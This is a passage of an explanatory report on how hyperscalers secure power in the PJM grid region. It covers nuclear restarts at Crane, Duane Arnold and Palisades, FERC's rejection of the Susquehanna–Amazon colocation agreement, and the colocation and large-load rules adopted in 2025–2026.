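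FERC approved the waiver on June 1, 2026, one day before the period in which Constellation could use it was due to begin. It found that the transfer would make better use of idle rights and could "potentially" let Crane operate fully before the end of 2030. PJM will determine through its own studies how much power Crane can deliver. According to Nuclear News, Constellation's executives had expected to restart the reactor even without the waiver. The waiver improved the company's chance of selling all of the reactor's power.

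Other developers can't count on the same treatment. FERC refused a waiver to Chestnut Run, a gas plant developer that wanted to change its equipment so it could start on time in 2030, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies Gas Plant Developer's Waiver Request to Change Equipment* (2026). FERC accepted PJM's argument that the change would require new modeling and disrupt the connection process.

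Constellation also had an advantage over a newcomer because it already owned a suitable plant with unused rights. If Eddystone had closed on time and nobody had claimed its rights within a year, they would have expired on May 31, 2026, freeing 760 MW. Constellation modeled giving them up and found the benefit would be spread too thinly to clear any of Crane's overloads. It also said the transfer should not affect any other project in Crane's study group. Even if that is right, the rights were worth far more to a company that could direct them to a particular plant than to the market in general.

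Microsoft had contracted for Crane's entire output, but the contract gave it no right to deliver that output into the grid. Constellation held spare delivery rights but needed FERC's permission to transfer them to Crane. A buyer may therefore control less usable electricity than it has contracted for, and a company that owns many old plants may have more influence than their output alone would give it.

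### Duane Arnold and Palisades

Two other US owners are trying to restart closed reactors. NextEra Energy owns Duane Arnold in Iowa and will sell most of its power to Google, according to *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (Stan, 2026). Holtec owns Palisades in Michigan, which has no hyperscaler backing it and will sell its power to electric cooperatives, which are customer-owned utilities.

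| | Crane | Duane Arnold | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 835 MW | About 610 MW | 805 MW |
| Closed | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Main buyer | Microsoft | Google | Electric cooperatives |
| Federal loan | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Loan per megawatt | $1.2 million | $3.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Restart target | Second half of 2027 | Early 2029, as announced in 2025 | End of 2026 |

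The loans are not the full cost of the restarts, but they suggest that Duane Arnold is much more expensive per megawatt than Crane. The plant's condition may be part of the reason. Duane Arnold was due to close in October 2020, but a windstorm damaged it that August and it never reopened. The Associated Press reports that replacing it with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save Iowa customers $300 million.

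Duane Arnold also needed help with its grid connection. In 2025, FERC waived some of the Midwest grid operator's rules so that the plant could use a process meant for replacing old generators, which might let it skip the ordinary queue. *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (Walton, 2026) reports that DOE finalized its loan on September 8, 2026. Regulators had not yet approved the restart.

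Palisades is the furthest along, and its restart shows that serious problems can still arise late in the process. Holtec had hoped to restart the reactor by the end of 2025. It finished the last major projects around the middle of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026), and began loading fuel at the end of August. In September, Holtec stopped loading after a fuel assembly tilted once workers had placed it in the reactor. The company had to have a special machine designed and built to retrieve the assembly.

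By November 30, all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 200°F (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the cooling system, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise power in stages. In October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright predicted that Palisades would restart before the end of the year, which is now less than four weeks away (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant will restart before end of year, Chris Wright says*).

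No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, so there is no completed restart to compare with Crane's schedule. Palisades shows that a restart can get this far without a hyperscaler, with a large federal loan, state money and ordinary utilities as customers.

The three restarts together would supply 2.25 GW, and other closed US reactors could probably add little or nothing to that. US owners closed 13 reactors between 2013 and 2022, including Crane, Duane Arnold and Palisades. At most of the other ten, workers have already cut up or removed major parts of the reactor. Palisades avoided this because Holtec announced its restart plan soon after the plant closed and had taken no irreversible steps.

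### Who benefits from the added supply

In Constellation's *Central Pennsylvania Rallies in Support of the Crane Clean Energy Center*, Bobby Hollis, Microsoft's vice president for energy, said the Crane agreement would bring "new, reliable, carbon-free electricity back to the PJM power grid" and help with the region's shortage. The objection is that Microsoft has bought everything the reactor will produce, leaving none for anyone else.

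As with Google's uprates, which claim is more accurate depends on whether Microsoft would have built the same data centers without the contract. It probably would have, because its data centers are spread across PJM and don't depend on a connection to Crane. If so, restarting Crane leaves other users with up to 835 MW more than they would have without it.

Constellation is adding 835 MW of supply at Crane, but its planned retirement of 760 MW at Eddystone would have reduced the net gain to 75 MW. It announced that retirement in 2023, before it signed with Microsoft, so the contract did not cause it. PJM can use both plants as long as DOE keeps the old Eddystone units available.

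Taxpayers carry some of the risk through the $1 billion loan, while Microsoft gets the agreed price and the clean-energy claim for 20 years. Rivals lose the chance to sign a contract with the only one of the three reactors that is in PJM's main Pennsylvania market area. But they lose no electricity they were already using, because the reactor had been closed for five years when Microsoft signed. In that respect, a restart takes less from other buyers than an equally large contract with a profitable plant that is already running.

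## Connecting a data center directly to a power plant: the Susquehanna case

Crane's biggest problem was a lack of transmission capacity. A data center on the plant's side of the grid connection doesn't have this problem, since its electricity never crosses the transmission lines. Its owner may also avoid waiting for a utility to connect it and paying the grid charges that other customers pay.

Talen tried to connect a data center directly to its Susquehanna nuclear plant. PJM called the arrangement the first of its kind between an existing nuclear plant and a large data center. Talen and Amazon agreed to abandon it in 2025, but the dispute over it shows the benefits of a direct connection for the buyer and the possible costs to everyone else.

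### How the data center attaches to the plant

Susquehanna has two reactors of 1,260 MW each, or 2,520 MW in total, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), though Talen uses slightly lower figures. The data center campus draws its power before the plant's equipment meets the lines of PPL, the local utility, so that power doesn't pass through the meter that records deliveries to the grid.

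The reactors also stay connected to the grid, because a nuclear plant can't run without outside electricity. Whenever the reactors are running, they therefore form one electrical system with the campus and the grid. If a reactor suddenly stops, power can flow backward from PPL's lines through the plant's equipment to the campus.

An isolation breaker is meant to prevent this. When the plant stops generating, redundant signals open the breaker, which cuts the campus off. The data center then gets no electricity from the grid or its usual reactor, and has to rely on its own generators or the plant's other reactor.

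Talen has committed the other reactor's capacity to PJM, so the data center could not count on it as a backup. Terms that PJM proposed in 2024 would have barred Susquehanna from installing equipment that switched the data center to that reactor automatically. Susquehanna would have needed PJM's permission first, and sometimes would also have had to buy replacement capacity. PJM could have refused if the grid needed the reactor, which is most likely during a heat wave or a cold snap. In this respect, a direct connection to a very large plant would have been less dependable than ordinary firm grid service.

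The plant also had to give up some of its capacity interconnection rights to make room for the data center. By early 2024, it had given up 148 MW at one reactor. PJM's proposed terms made such reductions hard to reverse. If the plant surrendered rights for 480 MW and the data center used only 240 MW, the plant would not automatically get the unused 240 MW back. It might still be able to sell the spare output as energy, but not as capacity. Idle servers could therefore tie up capacity that other buyers needed. This is less of a concern under Amazon's 2025 contract with Talen, because unused electricity goes to the market.

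### From 300 MW to a planned 960 MW

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | PJM files an agreement to study connecting large data centers on the plant's side of the meter. |
| March 2023 | FERC's staff accept terms for up to 150 MW behind each reactor, or 300 MW in total. |
| November 2023 | A reactor stops unexpectedly, and the campus draws power from the grid for several hours. |
| March 2024 | Talen announces the sale of the campus to Amazon. |
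| May 2024 | FERC's staff accept a further cut in the plant's capacity rights. |
| June 2024 | PJM asks FERC to allow 480 MW, with new terms for outages and backup. |
| November 2024 | FERC rejects the request. |
| April 2025 | FERC refuses to change its decision. |
| June 2025 | Talen and Amazon agree to move the campus to grid-connected supply. |

Nobody objected to the 300 MW arrangement in 2023, and FERC's staff accepted it under authority delegated by the commissioners. The commissioners had never voted on whether a data center could connect this way, or on what it should pay.

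Amazon paid $650 million for the campus, according to Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement—again* (2025), and planned to expand it to 960 MW. Its electricity purchases were to grow in steps of 120 MW from 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024). The existing permission therefore covered the first two steps and half of the third.

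PJM found in its studies that the plant could divert 480 MW to the campus without a material effect on the transmission system. Beyond that, it expected "generation deliverability violations", meaning that the lines could no longer reliably carry generators' output to customers. When 960 MW stops arriving from Susquehanna, other plants have to replace it, and their power takes different routes, which may not have enough capacity.

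Susquehanna had proposed equipment that could transfer the full 960 MW to the campus, but couldn't use it until the grid was upgraded. In September 2024, PJM filed a construction agreement for some of those upgrades, according to a company filing reproduced in TipRanks' *Talen Energy Susquehanna permitted to decrease amount of power supply provided*. A direct connection may therefore still require new lines to serve other customers, even though the data center doesn't need them for its own power.

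### Whether the data center used the grid

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities in PJM, asked FERC to hold a hearing on the 480 MW agreement or reject it. PPL, which had signed the agreement, supported it, as did Constellation and Vistra, which own nuclear plants and might want similar deals. Constellation accused the opponents of wanting to build more transmission and earn a return on it. Most of the companies involved had money at stake, so the arguments they made are more informative than which side they took.

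Exelon and AEP's main claim was that the data center would use the grid without paying for it. They argued that the reactors depend on the grid, so a data center that depends on the reactors does too. It would also need ancillary services, which keep the grid's voltage and frequency steady, provide reserves, and restart the system after a blackout.

Suppose the data center's demand falls by 50 MW within a few seconds. Nuclear plants don't usually adjust their output to follow demand, so the reactor would send an extra 50 MW into the grid and another plant would have to cut back. When the data center's demand recovered, the other plant would have to increase its output again. Neither change would show up as a purchase of electricity from the grid.

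Susquehanna replied that the data center was not a grid customer and had no right to grid power. Constellation added that a fully isolated data center needs no ancillary services, and that if anyone uses them, it is the power plant, which FERC has chosen not to charge. That argument is about who should pay, and it doesn't show that other plants would do no balancing.

PJM weakened its own side's case on this point. At a Maryland hearing in September 2024, it said that a colocated data center benefits from the transmission system and ancillary services "under any configuration". That same month, it told FERC that the Susquehanna agreement did not settle whether the data center used such services. The firm that monitors PJM's markets called complete isolation from the grid an "illusion".

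Exelon and AEP were probably right that the data center would use some grid services, but that doesn't mean it should pay as much as one that takes all its electricity from the grid. A fair charge might be anywhere between nothing and the full rate, and PJM's tariff had no obvious way to set it.

The tariff offered two kinds of transmission service. Network service covers a customer's whole demand, and PJM plans the grid to meet it. Point-to-point service reserves a path between two places. The proposed agreement described the data center as "not Network Load", and nobody had arranged point-to-point service for it. Exelon and AEP said this created a third category of customer that relies on the transmission system without paying for it. PJM said the phrase was only a statement of fact, since no network customer had asked PJM to serve the data center. Susquehanna's experts argued that the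 tariff offers transmission service but doesn't oblige anyone to buy it.

Constellation and Vistra also questioned FERC's authority. They said that the power would never enter the interstate grid and that the sale was a matter for Pennsylvania.

### The $140 million claim

Exelon and AEP estimated that the arrangement could shift as much as $140 million a year onto other customers. Their experts took a 480 MW data center running at 98% of its maximum and worked out what it would pay under one of PPL's rates for large customers. The total covered transmission, distribution, various PJM services and taxes. It comes to about $34 per megawatt-hour:

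480 MW × 8,760 hours × 98% = 4.12 million MWh

$140 million ÷ 4.12 million MWh = $34 per MWh

Susquehanna answered that the estimated amount was revenue PPL would receive if it served the data center, and that nobody else would have to pay it. It argued that PPL had built nothing for the data center, so there were no such costs to shift to other customers, and PPL was at most losing a chance to earn that revenue. PPL also thought the estimate overstated the effect on its customers. Exelon and AEP replied that their opponents had found no error in the calculation and offered no alternative figure. They argued that every user should help pay for the shared system, even if serving that user adds little to the system's cost.

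Which side is right depends on what would have happened without the direct connection. Suppose PPL's existing customers pay $1 billion a year for the grid.

| Where the data center connects | Cost of the grid | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the plant | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| To the grid, with no new lines | $1 billion | $140 million | $860 million |
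| To the grid, with new lines costing $200 million a year | $1.2 billion | $140 million | $1.06 billion |

The direct connection costs other customers $140 million a year compared with the second case, but saves them $60 million a year compared with the third. The connection itself doesn't raise their bills above what they were already paying in either case. Constellation thought something like the third case was typical, because other customers bear most of the cost of the grid upgrades that data centers require. Neither side showed which case applied to Susquehanna, so $140 million is best read as an upper estimate of a contribution that other customers might have received.

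The estimate also covers the whole 480 MW, although FERC's staff had already allowed 300 MW. If the charge is proportional to the number of megawatts, the extra 180 MW accounts for about $52 million of the estimate.

The same figure is roughly the most Amazon could save by connecting directly to the plant. A rival with an identical data center on PPL's wires might pay up to $34 more per megawatt-hour, which is a lot compared with the $65 to $85 that Amazon probably pays for electricity under its later contract. But the extra cost wouldn't keep a well-funded rival from running AI chips.

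### The outage of November 2023

An expert for Exelon and AEP noticed that one of Susquehanna's reactors stopped unexpectedly in November 2023, apparently without any interruption at the campus. This suggested that the campus had switched to the grid.

On October 22, 2024, ten days before FERC's decision, Susquehanna confirmed that the campus had drawn grid power for several hours instead of using the other reactor as intended. Susquehanna said it had paid the local transmission owner for the services it used, and that it had since changed the configuration and added equipment so that this could not happen again.

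The 2023 agreement already required equipment to keep grid power from reaching the campus and to disconnect the campus if the plant's generation failed. The outage came about eight months after FERC's staff accepted those terms, which is good evidence that a written requirement for isolation is not enough. A few hours of grid power matters little when a campus is in its early stages, but at 480 MW it could put a large new demand on PPL's system without warning, just after the grid had lost a reactor.

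PPL cited this danger as a reason to approve the new agreement, which had stricter rules for outages than the old one. It said rejection would leave PPL and PJM in an "untenable" position on reliability. The market monitor agreed that the new terms dealt with real problems, but argued against approval because the need for so many rules about plant failures showed that the data center was not really separate from the grid.

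### If every nuclear plant in PJM did the same

The market monitor was less worried about 480 MW than about the precedent. If the owners of all the nuclear plants in PJM made similar deals, it warned, the effects would be extreme:

- Power flows would change on a grid that utilities had built largely around those plants.
- More expensive plants would replace cheap nuclear energy, raising energy prices.
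- Capacity prices would rise because less capacity would be for sale.
- Emissions would increase as plants burning fossil fuels ran more.

Susquehanna's experts had a good answer to part of the monitor's warning. If a company is going to build a data center anyway, it should affect energy prices about the same wherever it connects. The warning is really about growing demand, and banning direct connections would not stop that growth unless it also kept the data centers from being built.

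But connecting directly can change when and where a data center gets built. If a site beside a reactor is ready three years before a utility could serve the same company elsewhere, other customers face three more years of high demand, possibly before anyone can build new plants. The monitor also pointed out that PJM had not explained how it would meet rising demand even if no large plants left its system.

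Another difference is that the data center would use the second reactor as backup. Exelon and AEP said the reactor would break its commitment to PJM's customers whenever it served the data center, and asked whether Susquehanna could be paid twice for the same capacity. PJM's rules on permission and replacement capacity were meant to prevent this. They would probably work on an ordinary day, but replacement capacity is hardest to find when the whole region is short of power.

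### What FERC decided on November 1, 2024

FERC did not rule on most of these arguments. It decided a narrower question, which was whether PJM had justified using a non-standard agreement.

In 2003, FERC's Order No. 2003 required transmission providers to use a standard agreement when they connect large power plants. The aim was to make connections faster and to stop providers from favoring some plants, especially their own. A provider can still propose different terms for a particular plant, but FERC accepts them only in a small number of extraordinary cases. The provider has to show that the changes are necessary because of "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors", not just that they are as good as the standard terms or better.

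By a vote of 2 to 1, FERC held that PJM had not shown this. PJM said it had written the terms for Susquehanna's particular circumstances. But many of them closely matched a guidance document on colocation that PJM had published a few months earlier for use across its region. FERC pointed to the terms on:

- using the second reactor as backup, and getting permission to do so;
- coordinating outages;
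- distinguishing the data center's electricity from the power a plant uses to run itself;
- declaring that the data center was not network load;
- adding more data centers later.

Other companies wanted similar arrangements, and FERC took this as further evidence that the terms did not meet a need unique to Susquehanna. PJM had made this conclusion easier to reach by explaining that it included the term on the plant's own power because other companies had claimed to be confused about it, although Susquehanna was not.

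PJM lost partly because its terms might have suited other plants too. The reasoning is that terms fit for general use belong in the tariff, where every plant owner can see and request them. Otherwise PJM could offer them to one owner and refuse them to another. This is a sensible protection for rivals, but it left Susquehanna with no alternative in the short term, because PJM's tariff had no such terms and its members had failed for almost two years to agree on any.

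FERC said the filing left several important questions unresolved and declined to answer them. It did not find that the data center would use the grid without paying, that $140 million was the right figure, or that the arrangement was unsafe. It also did not decide whether Pennsylvania or FERC had authority over the sale.

### Christie's and Phillips's opinions

Two of the five commissioners, Mark Christie and Lindsay See, formed the majority that decided the case. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, and David Rosner and Judy Chang did not participate.

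Christie wrote separately to stress that the rejection was "without prejudice", meaning that the parties could try again. He said he had an open mind and that this arrangement might be acceptable if someone proved the case for it. He wrote that colocation could have "huge ramifications" for reliability and consumers' costs, and he worried that others would cite an approval as precedent for similar deals.

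Phillips thought the exception for unusual agreements was meant for first-of-a-kind arrangements like this one. He saw no sign that the guidance document would apply to every colocated data center. He would have accepted the agreement and required PJM to report regularly on how it worked, including how the data center got its backup power. PJM could have developed general rules in the meantime.

He also called the decision a step backward for reliability and national security, because the United States needs data centers to keep its lead in AI. The majority replied that he had given no details of how the order would harm either. That reply was fair on national security, but Phillips had the better argument on reliability, because the campus could keep growing to 300 MW under the older agreement without the stricter rules that PPL wanted.

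Despite his vote, Phillips wrote that data centers should pay their fair share for using the grid, like every other customer. But he opposed the utilities' solution. In a later statement published by FERC, he explained his vote to reject tariff changes from Exelon's companies that would have required all colocated data centers to take either network or point-to-point service.

### Why this was not a ban

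Opponents argued that the agreement could raise public power bills and affect the grid's reliability. Christie took the possibility seriously, but FERC did not make that finding. News reports still often described the decision as a judgment on colocation itself. Data Center Dynamics, for example, wrote that FERC had found the agreement could have these effects.

The existing permission for 300 MW also remained in force. Talen said after the decision that Amazon could go ahead with the first phases of the campus, and Amazon did. In May 2025, Talen told investors that the campus had power under the 300 MW agreement and was growing toward 120 MW (MarketBeat, *Talen Energy Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The refusal had therefore not yet kept Amazon from getting any electricity it was ready to use.

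Even so, Amazon had permission for less than a third of the 960 MW it planned, and no clear way to get the rest. Developers who wanted a similar connection had to show that their terms were unique or wait for PJM to change its tariff. Talen predicted a "chilling effect" on economic development in Pennsylvania, Ohio and New Jersey. It had an interest in saying so, but a developer could reasonably hesitate to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a site under those conditions.

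In December 2025, FERC held PJM responsible for this uncertainty, finding its tariff unjust and unreasonable because the rules for plants serving colocated customers were not clear or consistent enough (FERC, *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*, 2026).

### The appeal and the move to the grid

Talen asked FERC to reconsider in November 2024. FERC did not answer within 30 days, which allowed Talen to go to court, the American Public Power Association reported. Talen's subsidiary Susquehanna Nuclear did so in January 2025.

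On April 10, 2025, FERC confirmed its decision, again by 2 to 1. It also clarified that other companies could still file non-standard agreements for colocated data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). PJM appeared to have withdrawn its guidance document in March, which might have weakened the main reason for the rejection, but FERC did not consider this. FERC later told the court that the case depended on the evidence available in November 2024 and that Susquehanna had not asked to reopen the record.

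Part of the appeal concerned the meaning of the word "other" in FERC's test for allowing a non-standard agreement. Susquehanna argued that the test listed three separate grounds, and that only the last, "other unique factors", required anything unique. On that reading, a specific reliability concern would be enough even if other plants shared it. FERC replied in its *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) that "other" implies every ground on the list must be unique, just as "an inn, hotel, motel, or other place of lodging" implies that a hotel is a place of lodging. FERC's reading is more natural grammatically and better fits the purpose of the test, since almost every plant has some reliability concern of its own.

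The court may never need to settle this. In June 2025, Talen and Amazon signed the contract for up to 1,920 MW of grid-connected supply and agreed to move the existing campus to the grid too. The campus would keep its direct connection of up to 300 MW until the move, planned for spring 2026. FERC argued that the appeal was now pointless because Susquehanna was giving up the arrangement at issue in the appeal. The court had not ruled by early October 2025 and appears not to have ruled since.

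Amazon ended up contracting for twice as much power as it had planned to take directly. It didn't need a direct connection to secure Susquehanna's output for the long term. Without one, though, Amazon has to pay for transmission and distribution, and a utility has to connect each new data center Amazon wants to supply.

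## Getting and keeping a grid connection under the rules made since 2025

FERC's 2024 decision on Susquehanna left PJM without standard terms for connecting a data center directly to a power plant. On December 18, 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write them. Under the new rules, such a data center can pay for the right to draw all its power from the grid at any time, or accept limits on that draw in exchange for a lower price and often an earlier start.

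### Why FERC found the old tariff unlawful

The Federal Power Act lets FERC order changes to a tariff that it finds "unjust and unreasonable". *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable, partly because plant owners couldn't tell what they had to do to supply a colocated data center, and because utilities within PJM handled their requests differently.

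The tariff also had no service for data centers willing to limit their use of the grid. Under ordinary network service, PJM might build lines for demand that such a data center would never place on the grid, and charge other customers for those lines.

FERC also settled part of the argument it had avoided in the Susquehanna case. It found that a colocated data center benefits from two grid services even when it takes no energy from the grid: regulation, which balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and black start, which restarts the system after a blackout. Exelon and AEP had been right about those two services, and colocated data centers now have to pay for them.

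The last problem was netting, a PJM rule that let customers with their own generators subtract the generators' output from the demand on which they paid for transmission. PJM designed it for small users, "like a warehouse with solar panels". A 500 MW data center with a 450 MW generator could have paid for only 50 MW, but if the generator failed, PJM would have had to supply all 500 MW without having planned for it. FERC gave existing users of netting a three-year transition. According to the National Law Review, in June 2026 FERC accepted a 50 MW limit on netting, which applies to the customer's demand, not the size of its generator.

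The owner of a power plant that supplies a colocated data center now has to name a customer, such as a utility or a power trader, that will take and pay for transmission service for the data center. Otherwise, the owner has to disconnect the plant from PJM's grid entirely, which isn't practical for a nuclear plant.

An existing plant must also pay for any grid upgrades the change requires, and it can't start supplying the data center until they are finished. A direct connection is therefore quick only where the grid can lose the plant's output without needing upgrades. At Susquehanna, PJM expected that to be possible for 480 MW but not for 960 MW.

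### The choice of services

A colocated data center can still have ordinary network service. It must then pay for its full demand, without subtracting what the plant supplies, and wait for any grid upgrades needed to serve that demand. PJM also buys generating capacity on its behalf.

FERC created three alternatives:

- Interim non-firm service is for a data center that has asked for network service and is waiting for the upgrades. It pays the network rate for transmission but nothing for capacity, and PJM can cut its grid supply before that of firm customers. The service ends when the upgrades are complete.
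- Firm contract demand gives the data center a fixed number of megawatts from the grid, with the same priority as other firm customers. It pays for transmission and capacity on that amount only, and faces a penalty if it takes more.
- Non-firm contract demand lets the data center reserve spare grid capacity for anywhere from an hour to a month. There is no capacity charge, but PJM cuts this service in an emergency before it cuts firm customers.

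A data center can combine the two kinds of contract demand, but can't combine either with network or interim service. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* lists faster access to power as a benefit of interim service, since a large data center would otherwise probably have to wait for every upgrade. PJM still has to determine that it can provide the service reliably, so a data center in a congested area may get only part of what it asks for, or nothing.

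### An example: a 500 MW data center beside a plant that supplies 450 MW

Suppose a data center needs 500 MW and gets 450 MW from the plant next door. It normally draws 50 MW from the grid, but would need all 500 MW if the plant stopped.

The table compares costs using illustrative round numbers. It assumes that each megawatt costs $50,000 a year for transmission and $120,000 a year for capacity, and that non-firm contract demand is 20% cheaper than firm transmission. It also assumes that PJM can offer the full 500 MW under interim service. The costs leave out energy, upgrades, regulation and black start.

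| | Network service | Interim non-firm | Firm contract demand, 50 MW | Non-firm contract demand, 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When grid service can start | After upgrades for 500 MW | Before those upgrades | After any upgrades for 50 MW | When the grid has 50 MW to spare |
| Pays for transmission on | 500 MW | 500 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Pays for capacity on | 500 MW | Nothing | 50 MW | Nothing |
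| Cost per year | $85 million | $25 million | $8.5 million | $2 million |
| Power if the plant stops on an ordinary day | 500 MW | 500 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Power in a grid emergency, with the plant running | 500 MW | 450 MW | 500 MW | 450 MW |
| Power if both happen at once | 500 MW | None | 50 MW | None |

Even network service isn't guaranteed, because PJM may have to cut ordinary customers in a very severe emergency. The 450 MW under interim service also depends on whether the tariff lets the plant keep supplying the data center after PJM cuts the data center's grid supply.

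In this example, firm contract demand would save the plant and data center together $22.5 million a year, which is the transmission charge on 450 MW. Firm contract demand costs only a tenth as much as network service, but that comparison leaves out lost capacity sales. To supply a data center that isn't on network service, an existing plant has to give up the matching capacity interconnection rights. The plant here would lose the chance to sell 450 MW of capacity, worth $54 million a year. With network service it could keep selling that capacity, which would bring the net cost to the plant and data center together down to $31 million a year.

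In exchange for that saving, the data center has to cope when the plant stops. Automatic equipment would have to cut the data center's grid demand to 50 MW almost at once. It would need 450 MW of backup generators or batteries, or have to shut down most of its servers. A company training an AI model might be able to save its progress and pause, but a company answering customers' requests would find it harder to pause.

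For a planned outage, such as a month of refueling, the data center could add 450 MW of non-firm contract demand to its 50 MW of firm service. That would cost another $1.5 million, for a total of $10 million for the year. The data center would have to reserve the power in advance, and the grid would need enough to spare, so this option wouldn't help if a reactor stopped without warning on a hot afternoon.

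FERC also wants to prevent customers from switching back and forth between firm and non-firm service. PJM usually buys capacity about three years ahead, so a customer could otherwise avoid the capacity charge when it expected high prices and return when it expected low ones. PJM proposed that customers give 42 months' notice before ending contract demand service.

### The price of non-firm service and the cost of staying connected

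On June 18, 2026, FERC set the main terms for the three services and opened the services to other customers that have their own generators and are willing to limit their use of the grid. Utilities in PJM wanted the same maximum rate for non-firm and firm contract demand, with possible discounts later. FERC told them to propose either a lower maximum for non-firm demand or discounts open to all, because customers should pay less for a service that PJM can interrupt.

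NOVEC, an electric cooperative, objected that a data center in an area with plenty of spare grid capacity would get nearly firm service at a discount, and could switch to firm service when the area filled up. FERC replied that PJM would have to study a request to switch, and that the customer would have to wait for any upgrades. In the meantime, the customer's payments would help cover the cost of lines that would otherwise sit partly idle. This is a good answer, and it means that a data center cannot use non-firm service to reserve a place on the grid years ahead.

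FERC did not settle how much a colocated data center should pay just for being connected to the grid. The utilities proposed a "grid reliance charge" on the part of the data center's demand that the plant supplies. They put the charge at 25.8% of the transmission rate, before a local adjustment. In the example, the charge would be about $5.8 million a year on the 450 MW.

Vistra argued that a data center taking no power from the grid uses it only for regulation and black start, which account for 0.5% of PJM's billings. Applying that percentage to the same 450 MW gives about $113,000. NOVEC convincingly objected that the price of black start is a poor guide to the cost of the wires that deliver it. But Constellation pointed out that the utilities' figure includes equipment sized to meet peak demand, and a data center that takes nothing at the peak doesn't need equipment that large.

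FERC postponed the decision until it has seen how customers use the new services, according to Troutman Energy Report. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with waiting but worried that data centers taking little or no transmission service could leave other customers to pay the costs. The Susquehanna dispute over a fair contribution therefore remains unresolved, although the new tariff does make someone responsible for paying.

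### Rules for data centers that connect through the grid

Most data centers aren't beside a power plant. For them, the more important decisions of June 18 were the orders telling grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the one addressed to PJM, suggests defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kV. It asks PJM and its utilities about four subjects:

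- how a large user applies for service, and how PJM studies the request;
- what grid upgrades cost, and how to recover that cost from the customer;
- whether large users that can reduce their demand should have services like the new ones for colocated data centers;
- how to treat a power plant and a large user that are close together on the grid, for example no more than two substations apart.

The last of these could give a data center some of the benefits of colocation without a direct connection. If PJM studied a new plant and a nearby data center together, it might find that they needed fewer upgrades than either would need alone.

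FERC also said it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, and it told PJM to give companies time to finish agreements that were nearly complete. This is fair to companies that have already invested, but it also favors those that signed early, because a later rival may have to meet stricter conditions to get the same connection.

Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for grid upgrades, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. FERC had asked for clearer information about those costs and a standard agreement for recovering them, but an agreement with one customer doesn't determine how to divide the cost of a line that many customers use.

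### The plan FERC rejected in October 2026

PJM has too few power plants as well as too few power lines. During the colocation case, it suggested keeping customers on interim service until there was enough generation for them. FERC found this too broad and limited interim service to the time needed to build the power lines.

PJM then tried to deal with the shortage of generation through a separate plan. New data centers that didn't bring enough new capacity of their own could still have connected if they agreed to be the first cut off when the grid was short, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026).

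Under PJM's plan, a contract for a new power plant could have given the buyer priority in a shortage as well as electricity. A hyperscaler with contracts for most of the new plants could have kept running while PJM cut off its rivals. Without the plan, such contracts don't give a company that priority, but a shortage may affect everyone, including customers who did nothing to cause it.

FERC did let PJM change how it tracks very large new users, as Breslin (2026) reports in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC's rejection of parts of the plan also left the interim non-firm service in place, since that service deals with unfinished grid upgrades and comes from FERC's own orders.

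### The November filings and what is in force

Grid operators originally had 60 days to answer the June orders, according to the law firm White & Case. They filed their proposals on November 16. PJM proposed to study requests from large users and power plants together in one yearlong review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity, and clearer information about costs.

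A joint review could help a newcomer if PJM keeps to the schedule. A developer that knew its result within a year could still change its site or design before ordering most of its equipment. But finishing a study in a year doesn't mean PJM's utilities can build the necessary lines any faster.

| Rule in PJM | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A new plant serving a colocated data center can ask for a grid connection smaller than its full output | FERC accepted the tariff changes in April 2026. |
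| Three new services for colocated data centers | FERC set the main terms in June. PJM and its utilities had 60 days to file the remaining details and rates. |
| A 50 MW limit on netting | FERC accepted the limit in June but ordered changes to how it works. Existing users have a transition period. |
| A grid reliance charge | FERC has put off the decision. |
| Cutting off data centers first if they bring no new generation | FERC rejected this in October. |
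| Better tracking of very large users | FERC allowed this in October. |
| A single one-year study for plants and large users | PJM proposed this in November, and FERC has yet to decide. |

The April change helps a developer building a plant and a data center together. According to Van Ness Feldman, if a new 500 MW plant will send at most 50 MW into the grid, the developer can ask for a 50 MW connection, and PJM will base the upgrades on that amount. The developer can therefore avoid paying for a much larger connection than it needs.

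These rules apply to PJM. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), expects FERC to take a similar approach elsewhere. But in some states all retail customers have to buy from the local utility, so a plant owner can't sell directly to the data center next door, whatever transmission services are available.

### Whether PJM may refuse a large data center

PJM can make a customer wait for firm service until the necessary lines are ready, but it is much less clear whether PJM can turn a data center away because the region has too few power plants.

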